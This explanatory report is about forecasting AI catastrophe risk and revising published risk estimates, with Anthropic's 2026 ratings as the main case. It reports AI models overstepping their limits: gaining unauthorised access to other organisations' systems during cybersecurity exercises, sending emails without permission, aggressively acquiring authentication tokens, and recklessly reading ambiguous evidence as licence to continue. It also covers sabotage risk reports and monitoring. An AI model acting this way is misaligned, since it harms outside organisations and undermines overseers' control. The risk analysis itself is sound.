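Forecasters can predict smaller events that would probably come before a catastrophe, much as the Oak Ridge engineers studied plant faults. In May and June 2026, LEAP asked for the chance that AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median answer of 62% from experts and 70% from superforecasters. Both groups gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it happens, would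 come by 2031. The experts' two answers imply a chance of about 15% by then, which researchers can check in five years.

Questions like this can test how well someone judges the early steps of a risk model, such as how often safeguards fail, but not how well they judge the step from a serious incident to a catastrophe. Some LEAP forecasters expected a serious incident to prompt governments to impose protective rules, which might make a catastrophe less likely.

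The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides direct evidence on whether short-term forecasting skill can settle disputes about long-term risk. The correlations between participants' accuracy on resolved questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, so the most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the rest. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, adds that people with good records of forecasting AI's capabilities have done worse on politics and the economy, which increasingly shape how AI turns out.

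#### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. LEAP asked for the chance that an AI catastrophe would kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years:

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These answers show how much a forecaster's estimate depends on the speed of AI progress, which people can observe. They are not much easier to score, because the catastrophe is still unlikely. The same survey's cybercrime forecasts are easier to score. The median expert expected losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 if progress was slow and $70 billion if it was rapid. Only one of the two conditions can come true, so researchers can never check the other forecast or the difference between them.

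A conditional forecast also doesn't show what would happen if someone deliberately changed the condition. Suppose a company adds extra monitoring only to its most dangerous models. A good forecaster would then give a higher chance of an incident for models with extra monitoring, even though the monitoring prevents incidents. Astral Codex Ten describes one way to study such effects. Researchers ask AI systems to forecast a strategy game, then reload a saved game, change one thing and play it again. This lets them observe both outcomes, which they can't do in the real world.

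#### Predicting another group's answer

Researchers can also score people on questions that will never be resolved, by how well they predict the answers of another group of skilled forecasters. If each team expects the other to look hard for the truth, the best way to predict the other's answers is to look hard for it too.

Scoring two teams on how well they predict each other's answers cannot detect a mistake that both teams share. If the true yearly chance of a catastrophe is 5%, but both teams say 0.1% and expect the other to say the same, both will get perfect scores. Two teams of NASA managers would have predicted each other's estimates of Space Shuttle risk very well, even though those estimates were far too low.

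Forecasts of what a panel will say are also easy to misreport. Suppose a forecaster expects exactly 30% of a panel to say in 2030 that AI progress has been rapid. She is sure that most of the panel will say it wasn't rapid, which is different from giving rapid progress a 30% chance. The Forecasting Research Institute made an error of this sort when it first reported a LEAP question about panellists' future answers, and it corrected the text after readers objected (see the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*).

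#### Disagreement between ranges

Analysts can sometimes detect overconfidence before they know the answer, because two ranges that do not overlap cannot both contain the truth. Suppose ten experts give 90% ranges for the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Five say 0.001% to 0.01% and five say 1% to 10%. At least half of the ranges must be wrong, so the experts are overconfident as a group. *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) similarly examined readers' 90% ranges for AI developments in 2027 and 2030 before they could be graded, and concluded that readers were probably overconfident. The check cannot show that ranges are well calibrated, since experts who all give the same range may all be wrong.

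### A calibration log

A developer can build its own record by writing down forecasts of evaluation results, incident counts and safeguard failures before it learns the answers. Dating the forecasts matters because hindsight makes results look predictable. For a similar reason, *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on several studies in which AI appeared to beat superforecasters. Those studies used questions that had already been resolved, so information about the answers could leak into the forecasts.

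Here is what one quarter's entries might look like for the company with the coding agent. All the numbers are invented. The last column scores a simple rival forecast, made by extending the recent trend:

| Question | Company's forecast | Result | Company's score | Trend's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model's result on a hacking test, in percent | 70 to 85 | 91 | 135 | 20 |
| Customers who report a deleted file | 20 to 60 | 45 | 40 | 60 |
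| Days on which a publicly known trick defeats the filters | 5 to 15 | 12 | 10 | 27 |
| Will monitoring fail for more than an hour? | 10% | No | 0.01 | 0.06 |

The first three forecasts are 90% ranges and have interval scores, while the last has a Brier score. The company should compare scores within each row instead of averaging them down a column, because the rows use different units, such as percentage points on a test and days without working filters. This quarter, its staff forecast incidents and safeguards better than the trend did but badly underestimated the new model. If a company's staff regularly forecast worse than the trend, it should use the trend instead.

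Each entry in the log needs a definition that will still apply when the result arrives. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI removed that category, so nobody could score the answers. LEAP asked when a major government would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. The US government's suspension of foreigners' access to two Anthropic models in June 2026 did not count, because Anthropic had already released them. Anthropic forecast that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, which over a year could mean a limit anywhere from 37 to 73 days. To log that forecast, Anthropic would have to choose one limit and say how likely it was to stay within it.

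Twenty 90% ranges are enough to reveal serious overconfidence but not mild overconfidence. A calibrated forecaster has about a 13% chance of missing four or more. That chance rises to about 59% for a forecaster whose ranges contain the truth 80% of the time, and a forecaster whose ranges contain it only 60% of the time will almost always miss at least four. These figures assume independent errors. If one unexpectedly capable model causes five misses in the same quarter, the company should treat them as closer to one miss than to five.

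The company can also use the log to estimate how much to widen future ranges. If errors follow a bell curve and its 90% ranges have contained the true value 60% of the time, the ranges need to be about twice as wide. On a logarithmic scale, the same correction would turn a range of 0.01% to 1% for the chance of a catastrophe into 0.001% to 10%. Nobody can check whether ranges for catastrophes need the same correction as ranges for incident counts, but staff who have been overconfident about incidents they see every quarter are unlikely to be better calibrated about an unprecedented event.

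## Revising a range when new evidence arrives

A log of past forecasts can show a developer how wide its ranges should be, but not how far to move one after an incident. Bayes' rule gives the size of the move. It is simplest in odds form:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false.

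### How far one incident should move an estimate

Suppose a developer starts the year thinking there is a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, that its evaluations miss serious misalignment. During the year, one of its models seriously harms an outside organisation. Staff had put the chance of such an incident at 40% if the evaluations miss serious misalignment and 10% if they do not, so the likelihood ratio is 4. Multiplying the original odds by 4 gives new odds of 4 to 19, which is a probability of 4/23, or about 17%.

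The overall risk is an average over the two cases, as in the earlier formula for arguments that may be flawed. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1% if the evaluations miss serious misalignment and 0.01% if they do not:

before: 5% × 1% + 95% × 0.01% ≈ 0.06%

after: 17.4% × 1% + 82.6% × 0.01% ≈ 0.18%

The estimate triples, although nobody has changed their mind about how dangerous either case would be. The size of the increase depends on the ratio of 4, which is a judgement. A ratio of 2 would raise the estimate to about 0.10%, and a ratio of 10 to about 0.35%. If staff had given the incident a 40% chance in both cases, the incident should not change their view of the evaluations, however alarming it was.

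Several incidents are harder to handle than one because they may not be independent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. If the cases were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 4, an analyst would multiply the odds by 4 four times, raising the 5% to 93%. But all four happened in exercises built by the same outside partner, where a misconfiguration had left the internet accessible. Treating them as one event would give 17%, which is probably too low because four different models were involved. If each case after the first had a ratio of 1.5, the result would be about 42%.

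A search that finds nothing is also evidence. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. But a first scan flagged 9.2 million of them as possibly involving internet access, so the rest are only weak evidence of how the models behave online.

### Why expected revisions average to zero

The developer in the example can work out in January what it will believe in December if nothing happens. A year without an incident has a 60% chance if the evaluations miss serious misalignment and a 90% chance if they do not. The likelihood ratio is two thirds, so the 5% falls to 3.4% and the overall estimate falls to about 0.044%. The chance of an incident, averaged over both cases, is 11.5%. The developer's expected estimate in December is therefore:

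11.5% × 0.182% + 88.5% × 0.044% ≈ 0.06%

If a developer follows Bayes' rule, the average of the estimates it might hold after seeing new evidence, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is, equals its current estimate. This holds for any evidence and any starting probability. If staff expect next year's evidence to raise their estimate on average, they already think the risk is higher than the published figure, and they should raise that figure now.

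In about eight years out of nine the estimate falls a little, and in the ninth it triples. The many small falls balance the one large rise, so a developer that reacts to incidents but ignores quiet years will end up with an estimate that is too high. Four quiet years in a row would cut the 5% to about 1%, but only if the models and the way people use them stayed much the same, and in practice they change every few months.

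A large revision does not prove that the earlier estimate was careless. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that anyone who made a major update after METR's November report on Anthropic's research speed must have misjudged that speed before. That goes too far, since the developer in the example can expect to triple its estimate one year in nine even if it has made no mistake. A series of large revisions in the same direction would be better evidence of a mistake.

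Some of the figures he cites changed only slightly. Estimates of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving went from at least 1.5 times the earlier rate to about 1.7 and then about 1.9 as analysts added newer models, including unreleased ones. All three lie within the 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. His criticism applies better to the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

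The rule about averages applies to estimates of one fixed quantity. A developer can expect next year's models to be riskier than this year's without breaking the rule, because the risk from next year's models is a separate quantity.

### When good evidence widens a range

Before the incident, the developer's 90% range could leave out the 1% case, which had only a 5% chance. The incident raises that chance to 17%, so the top of the range has to rise from about 0.01% to about 1%. The range now spans a factor of 100, even though the developer has learned something important.

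Evidence narrows uncertainty on average. For a yes-or-no question, statisticians measure uncertainty by the variance, p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 50%. The developer's variance starts at 0.0475, then rises to 0.144 after an incident or falls to 0.033 after a quiet year. The average of those two values, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 0.0455, slightly below the starting value. A developer whose ranges get narrower in every report is probably ignoring some of its evidence.

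A range can also widen without an alarming test result, because old evidence no longer applies. Axios reported that in August 2026 Anthropic was less confident than before in its assessment of how well its models could automate research, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

### Anthropic's ratings up to August 2026

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) began this sequence of ratings as practice for future obligations. The ratings stayed at some form of "very low" until August 2026, but the evidence behind them changed before then.

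On 11 February 2026 Anthropic published its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 and again rated the risk "very low but not negligible". The model was already known to act recklessly at times. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* lists some of the behaviour Anthropic disclosed, including sending emails without permission and aggressively trying to acquire authentication tokens. The company attributed the misalignment it had seen to the model's eagerness to finish its tasks.

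By April, when Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models", some of its older evidence had become weaker. Anthropic had relied on the good record of earlier models, but it gave that record less weight because the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than between previous releases. Its experiments in deliberately training misaligned models had used the much weaker Claude Sonnet 4 generation, which limited what they could show about the new model. Anthropic had also found errors in its training, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these posed significant risks yet, but wrote that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

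On 14 August Anthropic raised the rating for misalignment to "low", citing increased uncertainty after the recent cybersecurity incidents, even though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Anthropic had asked an instance of Mythos 5 to review the draft using internal documents and messages. The published review described the change as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides.

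METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) later examined the August report's other main judgement about autonomous AI, the risk from automated research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. It also found that the public version of the August report "overall understates" how much research was accelerating, as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR had access to internal data for about 11 weeks, until late October, so part of the disagreement may come from its having seen more.

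Anthropic plans to publish a risk report every three to six months, so the next is due between mid-November 2026 and mid-February 2027. On 5 November, its co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a separate report within weeks on how fast AI is progressing at the company and where the company stands relative to its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

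### Whether the August change reflected new evidence

In the worked example, new evidence raised the estimate by increasing uncertainty. An incident made the developer less sure of its evaluations, and this loss of confidence tripled the estimate. The Next Web wrote that Anthropic had raised its rating "to reflect uncertainty, not new evidence", but that contrast is the outlet's own, and the worked example contradicts it.

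The example also helps explain Anthropic's remark that its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating. After the incident, there is an 83% chance that the developer's evaluations are sound, in which case the risk is still 0.01%. The developer can honestly say that its original argument is probably right while publishing an overall estimate 18 times as high, because most of the risk comes from the 17% chance that the argument is wrong.

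The outlet's description would be right if the incidents were equally likely whether or not the evaluations worked. Anthropic's first account, on 30 July, came close to implying this. The company described three incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. Almost any capable model might do the same after being wrongly told that it had no internet access.

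By 9 September Anthropic had withdrawn that reading. Its researchers had re-run Mythos 5 from points within the incident, editing what it saw to make the target look more real. The model acknowledged more often that it might cause actual harm, but its behaviour did not meaningfully change until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that they had been reckless. It also wrote that it had seen no sign of misalignment this severe in its testing before release, which is close to the hypothesis in the worked example.

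A developer might reasonably have given the incidents a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in July and 4 in September. Its overall estimate would then have risen from 0.06% to 0.08%, and then to 0.18% without any further incident, because analysing an old event more carefully can produce new evidence.

However, none of the models in these incidents tried to conceal what it had done, worked with other agents or pursued a goal beyond its exercise, and Anthropic did not consider their behavior a new kind of misalignment. The incidents strengthen the hypothesis that evaluations miss serious recklessness but give little support to the hypothesis that models hide long-term plans, so a developer needs a separate likelihood ratio for each.

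The UK's AI Security Institute also treated events of this kind as evidence. After OpenAI and Anthropic models took unsanctioned actions during its own cybersecurity tests, the institute changed its procedures and described "a shift in the risk landscape", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). Anthropic's September analysis came too late to justify the August rating, but it suggests that the people who argued for raising the rating were right.

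### Four reasons a published estimate changes

New evidence is only one reason for a developer to publish a different number. It may also have corrected an error, changed its method or definition, or changed the system. Each has a different consequence for the old estimate:

| Reason for the change | Example from Anthropic in 2026 | What becomes of the old estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence | Cybersecurity incidents raised the misalignment rating to "low" | It remains a fair record of what the company knew |
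| Corrected error | A February rating went from "very low" to "low" six months later | It was wrong when published and needs a correction beside it |
| New method or definition | The threshold for novel weapons became narrower | Readers cannot compare it with the new one until someone recalculates it |
| Changed system | Mythos Preview was more capable than Opus 4.6 | It still describes the older model |

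The corrected error was that Anthropic overlooked contractors' platforms when it rated the risk from chemical and biological weapons in February. The models had not changed, but the company had been mistaken about its own safeguards.

Errors are sometimes hard to distinguish from new evidence. One of the four cybersecurity incidents took place in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the model Anthropic rated in February, but the company did not identify the incident until August. A useful test is whether a careful assessor with the information Anthropic relied on in February would have reached the same rating. In this case the assessor probably would have, so the incident is new evidence about an old model. It is also a reason to reconsider the February rating for sabotage, as Anthropic did for weapons, although this early version was trained differently from the company's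 newer models.

Changing the definition of a threshold can make a risk seem smaller even when the risk itself has not changed. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers. Since August it has covered AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic acknowledged that its models might give relevant attackers significant uplift but judged that the models did not meet the new threshold. A reader who saw only "threshold not met" in two successive reports would not know that the answer under the old wording might have changed.

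thezvi considers the new wording a reasonable description of the main threat but worries that it ignores other routes to a weapon. He accepts that developers must sometimes be able to relax their rules, since otherwise they would never dare to adopt strict ones. But he wants a much higher bar for changing a rule when a model is about to cross it. Publishing the result under both definitions for at least one report would let readers judge whether the change mattered.

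Changing the system can lower a risk as well as raise it. In a simulated version of the cybersecurity exercise, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for its newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The lower figure describes different models, so it is not evidence that the company had overestimated the danger from Mythos 5. It is also uncertain, because the newer models took these actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

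Often several causes act at once, and the total can then mislead. Suppose the company with the coding agent publishes a deletion rate of 1.0% one year and 1.9% the next. Its accountants would explain a change in profit line by line, and its testers can do the same:

| Step | Change, in percentage points | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Rate published last year | | 1.0% |
| Correction: the automatic checker had missed one deletion in five | +0.25 | 1.25% |
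| New definition: overwritten files now count as deleted | +0.35 | 1.6% |
| New evidence: customers' sessions are riskier than the tests were | +1.1 | 2.7% |
| New version of the agent | −0.8 | 1.9% |

A customer who saw only the two published rates would think the agent had become almost twice as dangerous, even though the new version deletes fewer files than the old one. The size of each step can depend on the order in which the company takes them, so the company should keep the same order every year. It makes sense to finish revising the estimate for the old version before moving to the new one.

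### Four decades of revising climate sensitivity

AI developers have published only a few successive estimates of the same risk. Climate scientists have been revising one range since 1979. Climate sensitivity is the long-run warming that would follow from a doubling of the carbon dioxide in the air. The first widely used range came from a US National Academy of Sciences panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, and most later ones from the IPCC:

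| Assessment | Range | Best estimate | Stated chance that the range is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charney panel, 1979 | 1.5–4.5°C | 3°C | "Probable error" |
| IPCC, 1990 | 1.5–4.5°C | 2.5°C | None |
| IPCC, 2001 | 1.5–4.5°C | None | "Likely" |
| IPCC, 2007 | 2–4.5°C | 3°C | "Likely" |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5–4.5°C | None | "Likely" |
| IPCC Sixth Assessment, 2021 | 2.5–4°C | 3°C | "Likely" |

Scientists may have learned something between 1979 and 2001 even though their range stayed the same, because the same numbers can express different amounts of confidence. Strictly, a "probable error" marks a range with a 50% chance of containing the true value, while "likely" means at least a 66% chance. If Charney's panel meant "probable error" strictly and its errors followed a bell curve, its 66% range would have been about 0.9 to 5.1°C. On that reading, keeping the same numbers in 2001 amounted to narrowing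 the range considerably.

In 2007 the IPCC raised the lower end of its climate sensitivity range to 2°C, and in 2013 it returned it to 1.5°C. By 2013 scientists had longer temperature records and better estimates of what was driving the warming, and several studies of the observed warming pointed to lower values than climate models did. The IPCC could not reconcile these lines of evidence, so it sensibly widened the range and declined to give a best estimate.

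The range published in 2021 was half as wide. Researchers had found that the unusual pattern of ocean warming in recent decades had probably made the climate look less sensitive than it will be in the long run, which explained much of the earlier conflict. The IPCC had also changed its method to combine evidence from physical processes, recorded warming and ancient climates, and no longer relied directly on the spread of results from climate models. That spread had grown from roughly 2.1–4.7°C in the previous generation of models to 1.8–5.6°C, so the old method might well have widened the range again.

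The true climate sensitivity is still unknown, so nobody can tell which of these ranges was best calibrated. But the revisions show that an honestly estimated range can narrow, widen and narrow again. Readers could follow the revisions because the definition of climate sensitivity stayed the same and the IPCC explained why it had moved the lower end.

Anthropic's misalignment rating does not have that continuity, because the models and the definition of the harm have changed between reports. A developer could create some continuity by re-estimating the risk from one old model in every report. Anthropic, for example, could repeatedly estimate the probability that the use of Claude Opus 4 in the summer of 2025 will contribute to a later catastrophe. Since the model and the period would be fixed, any change in the estimate would have to come from new evidence, corrections or changes in method.

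### Keeping a revision log

Every estimate should give the date of the system it describes and the date of the latest evidence behind it. Anthropic (2025) largely met this standard in its pilot report, which described the risk as of early summer and drew mainly on evidence up to 20 August. Anthropic stated that later edits clarified the situation as it then existed and did not introduce new safeguards. The August 2026 report covers the situation up to 15 July, but disclosures on 30 July contributed to its rating. The rating therefore describes the July models using what the company knew in August. The corrected February rating also uses that later knowledge to describe the situation in February.

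Developers should keep the old estimate visible next to the new one. Economists keep each dated version of official statistics, called a vintage, so that they can judge past forecasts by the data available at the time. If Anthropic replaced "very low" with "low" in the February report, nobody could later check how accurate the original judgement was. Wording such as "Very low (February 2026), corrected to low (August 2026)" would preserve both estimates.

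METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report, dated 11 February and 3 March, and published both reviews with an appendix on the differences. It also kept both an original and an updated review of the section on automated research, and recommended that readers use the original, which assesses the report as first received.

Small changes in wording belong in the log too, because they can change what a developer has claimed. Three days after publishing its April update, Anthropic added a dated changelog. According to one entry, certain statements about risk applied only to alignment failures like those already found in Mythos Preview, which is a much narrower claim than one about all future alignment risks. Readers can check the change against Anthropic's first version, which has its own web address. A log entry would be more useful if it also stated whether the change affected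 the rating.

A developer should also decide in advance which observations would change its estimate, and by how much. The April update has a section on observations that could change the assessment, which is a good start. Adding likelihood ratios would make it harder to explain an incident away after it happens. For the developer in the worked example, the plan for the year might look like this, with all the numbers invented:

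| What happens during the year | Chance if evaluations miss serious misalignment | Chance if they do not | New probability that they miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No serious incident | 60% | 90% | 3.4% |
| Harmful action no worse than behaviour seen in tests | 8% | 4% | 9.5% |
| Harmful action worse than anything seen in tests | 22% | 5.5% | 17% |
| Harmful action that the model tries to hide | 10% | 0.5% | 51% |

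Each of the two middle columns adds up to 100%, so staff have to state what they expect from a quiet year as well as a bad one. This also ensures that the possible revisions average out to the original 5%. The developer can attach a decision to each row, such as repeating the alignment assessment within a month if the outcome in the third row happens. Eventually something will happen that fits none of the rows. Staff will have to judge it after the fact, and they should record that they did so.

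Agreed ratios would have helped with the cybersecurity incidents, which resemble the third row because the behaviour was worse than before but involved no attempt at concealment. Without them, Anthropic had to decide what the incidents meant while explaining them to the public. In a letter to Congress, it described the incidents as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but it later walked this back, according to a list of criticisms quoted by thezvi. A revision log should include withdrawn explanations as well as withdrawn numbers, because the explanation determines the likelihood ratio.

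## What markets, revenue and competitors' releases can show

A developer should revise its risk estimate in response to a market event only if the event is more likely, or less likely, when the risk is high than when it is low, and only if the developer has not already counted the information behind it. The reactions of investors, customers and rivals are tempting to use as evidence because they come within days of AI news, while a developer may take months to revise an estimate.

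Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its next model will have a dangerous skill. An early test then gives a result that is three times as likely if the model will have the skill as if it won't, which raises the estimate to about 14%. The next day, shares in the developer's biggest investor jump because traders have read about the same result. The estimate should stay at 14%, because once the result was public, the shares were about as likely to jump whether or not the model would have the skill. Counting the jump as a second piece of evidence of the same strength would wrongly raise the estimate to 32%.

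Market events can also change a risk without providing evidence about how often a system fails. If sales of the coding agent double, twice as many customers are exposed to its faults. The company should record the extra sales as a change in use and not change its estimate of the failure rate.

### Bond yields around model releases

Share prices are hard to interpret because they depend both on expected profits and on how much investors value future money. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) therefore looks mainly at US government bonds, whose payments are fixed in dollars or tied to inflation. A bond's yield is the yearly return from holding it to the end. The yield falls when the bond's price rises. For example, a bond that pays $100 in ten years costs $67.56 at a yield of 4% and $68.21 at 3.9%.

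In a simple economic model, the yield after inflation depends on four things:

yield ≈ impatience + 2 × expected growth + yearly chance that savings become worthless − allowance for uncertainty

People who expect to be much richer or to die soon have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them a higher return. People who are merely unsure about the future save more, which lowers the return. The 2 is a common assumption about how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer.

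A rise of 0.1 percentage points in the yield could mean that investors see a 0.1-point higher yearly chance of extinction, or that they expect growth to be 0.05 points faster. It could also mean that they think AI is more likely to make everything so abundant that nobody needs savings, which would make savings worthless just as extinction would.

Andrews and Farboodi examined bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell, although both hope and fear about AI should have raised them. The average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds and lasted about six weeks. It began before the releases, possibly because some outsiders had early access to the models.

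To see whether this could be chance, they repeated the analysis on 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number of dates in each year. The result was significant at the 5% level within 15 trading days either side of a release, even after a correction for testing many bonds at once (p = 0.039), but not within 30 days (p = 0.13). A second test, which shifted the bond data in time instead of drawing random dates, gave weaker results for both periods.

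They then divided the releases using a Metaculus forecast of when general AI would arrive. The median date moved closer at the time of 17 releases and further away at the time of 13. Yields fell mainly around the first group, where the fall was significant for both periods in the random-date test. Yields did not rise significantly around the second group. This may be because even those releases were good news about AI in other respects, since forecasts of human-level AI by 2040 rose slightly around them.

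The result held up fairly well. One pair of releases came four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, but dropping any single date made little difference. Dropping certain pairs or trios of dates made the result statistically insignificant but did not change its direction. For longer-term bonds, the pattern remained after controlling for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news. Nvidia's shares and the S&P 500 index mostly moved as they did around random dates, even though Nvidia makes chips for several of the leading developers.

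The fall is much harder to interpret. In the simple model, the average release lowered the yearly growth investors expected by 0.049 percentage points, or lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of extinction or limitless abundance by 0.098 percentage points, or did some of both. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.93 percentage points, so investors would have had to put that yearly chance at about 3% or more in 2022, which is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi also consider the model's assumptions implausible.

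The prices of longer-term bonds rule out the simple explanation that only the fear of extinction changed. An ordinary government bond and an inflation-protected one that pay out on the same day would both be worthless after extinction, so a change in that fear alone should have moved both prices by the same proportion. The prices moved by different proportions, so some other belief must have changed too, perhaps about inflation.

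Several other explanations are possible. AI might enrich shareholders while the people who buy safe bonds expect to earn less. It might enrich people who save most of what they gain, and their savings would push up bond prices. Faster growth might also make the US government more likely to repay its debts, although the cost of insuring against an American default showed no strong pattern around the releases.

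The study provides reasonable evidence that investors expect AI to have large economic effects, but very little evidence about catastrophe. Greater fear of extinction should raise yields, so the observed fall is slightly more probable if investors became less afraid, but several other beliefs would produce the same fall. Even a price that isolated this fear would measure only what investors think. Bond traders have not seen the developer's monitoring logs or unpublished test results, so the developer should change its own estimate very little in response to theirs.

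### Revenue as a measure of capability

Revenue is more useful, as long as a forecaster uses it to predict the right quantity. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used it in a 2026 update to predict when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The group had previously relied on METR's time horizons, but nobody knows what length of task corresponds to such a system, so it added two methods, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on revenue.

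For the revenue method, the forecasters compared the leading developer's yearly revenue with an index of AI capability and found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. They then guessed how much revenue the leading developer would have when it first built an Automated Coder, and worked out when AI would reach the capability level corresponding to that revenue. Because the method ties revenue to capability instead of to dates, the forecast can account for changes such as a slowdown in building data centres. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expected growth to slow and used five- to sevenfold as their central estimate of the current yearly rate.

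Suppose the leading developer earns $50 billion a year, and a forecaster guesses that it will earn $1 trillion a year when it has an Automated Coder. If revenue grows sixfold a year, it will reach that level in about 1.7 years. If she guesses $5 trillion instead, reaching it takes 2.6 years. She can therefore be wrong about the revenue by a factor of five and be off by less than a year on the date, as long as growth continues at the same pace. If growth slows to threefold a year, reaching even $1 trillion takes 2.7 years.

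The group gave more weight to the speed-up of programmers than to revenue, which also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to customers. The method leaves out both factors. One forecaster became somewhat more confident because all three methods gave him about the same date, but he had chosen the inputs for all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The group acknowledged that it might have leaned towards its existing views, though its members mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing the inputs. The update shortened the group's timelines only slightly.

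Revenue is evidence of capability because customers pay more for models that can do more. A developer can use a rival's sales to judge how capable the rival's models are, especially if the rival publishes few test results. It has better evidence about its own models, and it should not count their sales as additional evidence when its test results already explain them.

Revenue is much weaker evidence about safeguards. The last factor in Anthropic's formula is the share of harm that safeguards fail to prevent, and a company's sales would grow at about the same rate whether that share was 1% or 50%. Customers notice frequent failures. If the coding agent deletes a protected file in 1% of sessions, a customer who runs 500 sessions a year is almost certain to lose a file, and many such customers will cancel. If it deletes a file in one session in 100,000, only one such customer in 200 will lose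 a file in a year. Even if all of those who lost a file cancelled, the company's revenue would barely change.

Weak safeguards can help sales. The filters Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 blocked some legitimate requests, and customers might prefer a rival whose model refuses less. If a developer loosens its filters and its revenue rises, it has learned that customers disliked the filters, but not whether the filters were necessary.

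Investment provides similar evidence to revenue. Andrews and Farboodi cite Wachter and Wachter, who argue that technology companies' spending on AI implies high expectations for economic growth, with large uncertainty. A company that spends heavily on data centres evidently expects to sell what they produce. It may also be able to train a more capable model sooner, which would give everyone less time to prepare. But it could spend the same amount whether or not anyone had found a reliable way to detect a misaligned model.

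### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. Suppose a contract on a serious AI incident next year costs 30 cents. A trader who puts the chance at 40% expects to gain 10 cents per contract, so she buys, which pushes the price up. Another trader who puts it at 20% sells, which pushes the price down. Traders who are more confident in their information tend to stake more, so the price can combine knowledge scattered among many people. On a busy market, a price of 30 cents is a reasonable first estimate that the event has a 30% chance of happening.

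A contract on human extinction can't work like this, because the buyer wins only if nobody is left to pay her. She should pay nothing for it even if she thinks extinction is likely. The seller keeps her money in every future in which money still matters. The price should therefore fall towards zero whatever the true risk is. The bond model also assumes that investors do not value payments after extinction.

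Two people can get round this by having the sceptic pay first. Suppose a sceptic gives a worried friend $100 now, and the friend promises to pay back $200 in ten years if humanity survives. This is in effect a loan, so the probability it implies depends on the interest rate. If the friend could otherwise borrow at 2% a year, she should expect to gain only if she thinks the chance of extinction within ten years is above 39%. If she would otherwise pay 7%, she should expect to gain at anything above about 2%. An outsider who does not know her finances cannot tell which threshold applies.

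Contracts on smaller disasters can pay out normally, but long waits distort their prices. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if AI causes a major disaster by 2040 costs 3 cents, and a trader is certain that no such disaster will happen. She can buy the opposite contract for 97 cents and collect $1 in about 14 years, but the same 97 cents in a bond yielding 4% would grow to about $1.68. She has little reason to make the trade, so the price can stay at 3 cents even if most informed people think the chance is far lower. Some markets pay interest on traders' stakes, which reduces the problem.

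Thin trading makes prices even less reliable. If only a dozen people trade a contract, one enthusiast with a few hundred dollars can move its price by several percentage points, and other traders may not bother to correct it. Specialised questions attract fewer people even on Metaculus, where participants make forecasts without betting money. Andrews and Farboodi report that more than 1,900 people had answered its main question about the arrival of general AI by June 2026. Only 344 had forecast how long superintelligence would take to follow an early form of general AI, and 144 had forecast when the world economy would first grow by 30% in a year. A question about how often one company's monitoring fails would probably attract even fewer people, and most of them would know little about the monitoring.

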